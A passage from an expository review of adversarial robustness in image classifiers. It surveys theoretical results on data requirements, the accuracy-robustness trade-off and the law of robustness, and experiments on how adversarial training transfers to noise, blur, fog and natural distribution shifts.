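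An attacker who can change each number by $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. After one example, the weights are mostly noise, and this drop is about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sigma d$. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise in the weights by $\sqrt{n}$, so the part of the drop due to noise falls to about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sigma d/\sqrt{n}$. To keep that part safely below $d$, $n$ must grow in proportion to $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, and therefore to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

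For example, let $d$ be 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, with $c=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. A classifier trained on one example has an error rate below 0.1% on unaltered inputs and about 98% on attacked ones. With ten training examples, the error rate under attack also falls below 0.1%.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any method has an average error rate of almost 50% under attack, which is no better than always giving the same answer. So for a fixed $\varepsilon$, robust learning needs about $\sqrt{d}$ times as much data as ordinary learning.

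The attack in this proof uses one fixed perturbation per class, so it does not depend on the classifier. The same limit therefore applies without an attacker if the class averages shift slightly in the worst direction between training and use. In this model, the same shortage of data causes vulnerability to both small perturbations and worst-case distribution shifts. Natural shifts rarely follow the worst direction, though, so the model does not imply that they are equally harmful.

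The need for extra data depends on the data source. In a second model, every input value is +1 or −1. Rounding an altered value to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds needs only one example. Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step to an ordinary digit network gave it almost the best robustness then known against changes of up to 0.1. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

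Later results support the data explanation. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison reached 75.28% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 47% in 2018. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which robust accuracy rose with network size and the amount of synthetic training data, then leveled off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fooled people.

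### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

More data may not make a classifier robust if the patterns that give the highest accuracy are fragile. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, even with unlimited data.

Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label $y$ (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but their average has mean $\eta y$ and a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{d}$, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

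An attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta$ can shift the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The average of the weak features then indicates the wrong label 99.9% of the time. With 3,072 weak features, the required change is 0.11, which is about a tenth of the noise in each feature and far too small to flip the strong feature.

The attack creates inputs with a correct strong feature and weak features that look like those of the other class. Such combinations also occur naturally, in the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of that 5%. It must therefore usually follow the weak features when the two kinds disagree, and so it errs on at least four-fifths of the attacked inputs that have a correct strong feature. These make up 95% of all attacked inputs, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%. In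 general, if the strong feature is correct with probability $p$, a classifier with accuracy $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a standard type of linear classifier and slightly more informative weak features, adversarial training finds this robust solution, while ordinary training finds the accurate but fragile one.

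One objection is that the attack may change the true label. In a typical attacked input that began with the label +1, the strong feature favors +1 by 19 to 1, but the weak features now favor −1 by about 66 million to 1. Among natural inputs with the same features, −1 is so often the correct label that the exceptions are about one in 3.5 million. If the data distribution determines the true label, the accurate classifier's new answer is correct, and the evaluation wrongly counts it as an error because it still uses the original label.

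The objection is weaker for photographs, since people decide what a picture shows and do not notice the fragile patterns. But a classifier limited to the patterns people use may lose real information about a data set's labels. Tsipras and colleagues note that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps for this reason. The theorem shows that such a trade-off can exist, but not how much of the accuracy lost in adversarial training is unavoidable.

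Their experiments show that the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy depends on the amount of data. With few training examples, it raised accuracy on unaltered handwritten digits, as extra data would. This benefit was smaller on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. With the full training sets, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, and stronger training attacks lowered it more. Bunzel's comparison shows that this loss of accuracy has become smaller but has not disappeared.

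Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, looked for the source of the loss of accuracy by measuring margins, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other. As they strengthened adversarial training on CIFAR-10, more test images had margins close to zero. The network had become less sensitive to every change in the input, including changes that distinguish one class from another, and more images ended up slightly on the wrong side of a boundary.

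Adversarial training also narrowed the gap between training and test performance on unaltered images. By that measure the network generalized better, although its test accuracy fell. The gap can be small even when error is high. For example, a classifier that always gives the same answer performs about equally badly on training and test images.

### How large a smooth network must be

A third explanation for vulnerability is that networks are too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a function's output per unit of change in its input. They consider functions with $p$ adjustable parameters, trained on $n$ examples with $d$ dimensions and noisy labels. If such a function fits its training data more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is, up to logarithmic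 factors, at least on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$ parameters, where $d$ is the input dimension. With only $n$ parameters and $d = 3{,}072$, the fitted function's Lipschitz constant must be on the order of 55.

The proof begins with a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$. If the data satisfy an isoperimetry condition like the one for Gaussian noise, a smooth function in high dimensions takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. The chance that it matches all $n$ random labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A class with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^{p}$ distinguishable functions, so for one of them to fit the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which gives the formula.

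Bubeck and Sellke give rough estimates that they call highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so if its effective dimension is between 15 and 150, a smooth fit needs about 1 million to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, far more than the robust networks of the time had.

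The ImageNet figure depends heavily on the effective dimension, which they assumed to be about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. They also cite an estimate of about 40 dimensions, which for 14 million images would require only about 560 million parameters. The largest robust networks already had that many. They caution that such estimates may be too low for this purpose, because a compact data set can behave as if it had more dimensions.

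The law also depends on the data distribution. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that for general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough to fit $n$ examples smoothly. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports that without the isoperimetry condition, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order $n^{1/d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the data. For 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, $n^{1/d}$ is only 1.01, so this version barely restricts smoothness.

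Von Berg and colleagues extend the law to classifiers, which have no useful Lipschitz constant because their outputs jump between labels. They instead use the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Under similar assumptions, a classifier that fits noisy training labels and keeps this distance large again needs about $nd$ parameters. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, wider networks had both larger distances and higher test accuracy, as expected if the two kinds of failure were related. But their fully connected networks were only about 50% accurate, so the pattern may not hold for more accurate ones.

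More and colleagues link smoothness to performance on new attacked data. They measure error as the squared difference between prediction and label, and write $s^2$ for the part of it that label noise makes unavoidable. If a function has a clean training error of $\hat R_0$ and a Lipschitz constant $L$, then its error on new inputs under attacks of length $\rho$ exceeds its training error under the same attacks by at least

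$$s^2 - \left(\sqrt{\hat R_0} + L\rho\right)^2.$$

With label noise of 0.10, a training error of 0.01 and $L\rho = 0.1$, the gap is at least 0.06. Without an attack, the same formula gives a larger gap of 0.09. Overfitting to noisy labels causes the gap and also affects unaltered inputs, so this result describes a shared source of adversarial and ordinary failures.

All these laws describe what smoothness requires, but a large network will be smooth only if training also favors smooth solutions. Salvatore and colleagues studied an undefended CIFAR-10 network, a Wide ResNet with about 36 million parameters. A smooth fit to the 50,000 training images might need only 1 million parameters if the effective dimension is about 20, yet the network's robust accuracy is 0%.

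### Robustness from better-separated features

Another proposal is to shape the features directly. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) attribute vulnerability to the way ordinary training arranges classes in feature space. They train a network one layer at a time, and train each layer both to help predict the label and to keep the ratio of the distances between classes to the distances within them close to a chosen value slightly above 1. They aim to produce compact, well-separated classes without sudden changes in features between nearby images.

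On handwritten digits and grayscale CIFAR-10 images, their networks were as accurate as ordinarily trained networks of the same design and lost less accuracy under both a single-step attack and random noise. This suggests that one change in training can reduce both failures. But the main tests used small fully connected networks and a weak attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) standardized testing on AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, because many defenses had looked more robust than they were. The improvement under noise is encouraging, since the broken defenses that Ford and colleagues tested did not improve under noise, but it is not a substitute for testing with stronger attacks.

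Salvatore and colleagues' comparison of 18 networks also supports a geometric explanation, but it does not show whether shrinking the class regions would reduce ordinary errors too.

### Whether robustness carries over to noise, blur and fog

The most direct test is to fix one kind of failure and measure the other. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) compared CIFAR-10 networks of the same design on images with 15 common corruptions. One network was trained normally, one with Gaussian noise, one adversarially, and one with AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations that its developers had tuned for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast changes because the test included both. Accuracy on each corruption is averaged over five severity levels.

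| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 88.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Changed contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

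Adversarial training made the network much better on noisy and blurred images and worse on unaltered and foggy ones. Whether it improved the network overall depends on the measure. Average accuracy on the corruptions rose from 77.3% to 81.0%, but the network did 8% worse if we divide its error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error and average the results. This second measure gives more weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handled well, such as fog, where the error rate nearly tripled from 10.0% to 27.4%.

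Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes across the whole picture (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, while random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so noise disturbs fine detail relatively more. Fog and contrast changes mainly affect low frequencies.

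The high frequencies in an image, which carry its fine detail, contain a surprising amount of information. Yin and colleagues trained and tested an ImageNet network on high frequencies alone, and it was about 50% accurate, although people could hardly see anything in the pictures. A network given only the lowest frequencies, which look like blobs of color, was over 30% accurate. A network trained in the ordinary way can use both kinds of information. Yin and colleagues propose that noise training and adversarial training make a network ignore fine detail and depend more on low frequencies, which fog disturbs.

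To check this, they added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two networks tolerated high frequencies far better but did worse at the lowest. When the added noise contained only very low frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others.

Frequency does not explain everything, however. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. Its accuracy on the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, although the training should have helped. They suggest that a network cannot easily learn to ignore low frequencies, because these carry so much of the information in natural images. Real fog also differs from random noise in ways that its average frequencies do not capture.

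Adversarial perturbations also aren't always fine detail. Those that fooled the ordinary network had more high-frequency content than natural images do, but those that fooled the adversarially trained network had about the same mix of frequencies as natural images. Removing fine detail, for example by JPEG compression, is not a reliable defense because an attacker can find errors at lower frequencies.

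### Newer models and natural shifts

Recent experiments show that robustness often fails to carry over even between two ordinary corruptions. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained vision transformer on 10,000 images that were either blurred or noisy. Despite the title, the images contained no adversarial attacks. With the strongest blur, training raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but hardly changed accuracy on noisy or unaltered images. Training on noise likewise helped with noise but not with blur.

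This differs from the results of Yin and colleagues, whose noise training helped with Gaussian blur but lowered accuracy on clean images. They trained on noisy images throughout, while Gao and colleagues made at most ten passes over a small set. A short correction may leave most of what a network has learned unchanged, which would limit both the side effects and the transfer. Gao and colleagues found some support for this, since a blurred image and its original shared about as many internal features after the extra training as before.

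Zimmerli and colleagues measured how scale affected 36 image models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They call their test images attacks, but most of the changes were masks, random perturbations, common corruptions and changes of artistic style, made without gradient search or a limit on their size. They counted how often such a change made a model misclassify an image it had classified correctly. On average, this rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for every tenfold increase in model size. The two effects overlap, because the larger models also tended to have more training data.

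Training data quality also seemed to matter. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on carefully selected images, failed on 10.3% of the altered images, and models with about 155 times as much training data did no better. Zimmerli and colleagues also trained networks on images partly covered by colored geometric masks. These networks generalized to masks of other shapes but not to masks in new colors.

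There is less evidence on natural shifts, where nobody alters the images. In the video experiments of Shankar and colleagues, adversarial training reduced the loss of accuracy between similar frames by only about 3 points. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) compares several ways of adversarially training a pretrained vision transformer. The tests include three sets of corrupted images and two natural shifts: a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set and ImageNet images from the same classes.

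The proposed method, which updates only some of the weights, lost a smaller share of its accuracy than updating all the weights did on three of the five test sets. It also had the highest accuracy when an attack was added to a shift. The way adversarial training is done therefore affects how well it transfers. But because all the networks compared were adversarially trained, the results don't show whether ordinary training would have handled the natural shifts better.

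### What the four views predict

The table compares these results, and the earlier ones on letters, curves and noise, with what we would expect under each view of adversarial examples. "Attacks" here means small pixel changes, and the rows on data and size assume ordinary training.

| Change | Attacker's intent | Position off the data | Ordinary errors found by search | Learned patterns | Observed |
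|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More data | No specific prediction | Fewer ordinary errors, attacks still work | Attacks become harder if errors in noise fall | Fewer ordinary errors, attacks still work | Fewer ordinary errors, attacks still work |
| Noise training | No specific prediction | Attacks become harder if the noise covers directions off the manifold | Attacks become harder as errors in noise fall | Attacks become harder if noise hides fragile patterns | Large gain in noise, usually a smaller one against attacks, losses on fog and contrast |
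| Adversarial training | Attackers switch to other changes | Attacks become harder, little effect on ordinary errors | Attacks become harder and errors in noise fall | Attacks become harder, clean accuracy may fall | Attacks become harder, gains on noise and blur, losses on clean and foggy images |
| Larger networks | No specific prediction | Little effect on attacks | Attacks become harder if errors in noise fall | Little effect, unless superposition is the main cause | Fewer errors on altered images, large undefended networks still easy to attack |

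Among adversarially trained networks, larger ones resist attacks better. Bubeck and Sellke report that several studies found this, and that size improved robust accuracy more than ordinary accuracy. This fits the law of robustness, since a network needs both enough parameters to fit the data smoothly and a training method that finds such a fit.

The attacker-based view makes few predictions because it concerns who supplies the inputs, not how the network treats them, so the results neither support nor undermine it. However, its one clear prediction is that attackers will switch to changes outside the limit used in training. This agrees with the background changes and lines that caused the digit network of Mądry and colleagues to misclassify images.

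The view that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold correctly predicts that more data alone will not stop attacks. It can also account for the gains in accuracy on noisy images, because these lie off the manifold of clean images. But it does not explain why adversarial training makes a network worse on foggy images. The search view predicts the link between attacks and errors on noisy images, which most of the experiments confirm, but it has a similar difficulty with fog. If attacks and errors on foggy images belong to a single error set, a remedy that pushes errors away from clean images can evidently move them toward foggy ones.

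Learned patterns explain the losses on fog more naturally. A network that stops using fine detail has to rely on something else, and its new errors occur where the replacement fails. But this explanation is easy to adjust after the fact, because nobody can yet list the patterns a network uses and predict which corruptions will disturb them. Yin and colleagues made such a prediction about training on noise that resembled fog, and it was wrong.

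Still, the poor transfer between attacks and fog does not show that they involve different kinds of failure, because transfer can also be poor between changes made without reference to a network's weaknesses. Training on blur did not help Gao and colleagues' network with noise, and training on masks of one color did not prepare Zimmerli and colleagues' networks for masks of another color. If poor transfer were enough to establish a separate kind of failure, ordinary errors would also have to be divided into many kinds.
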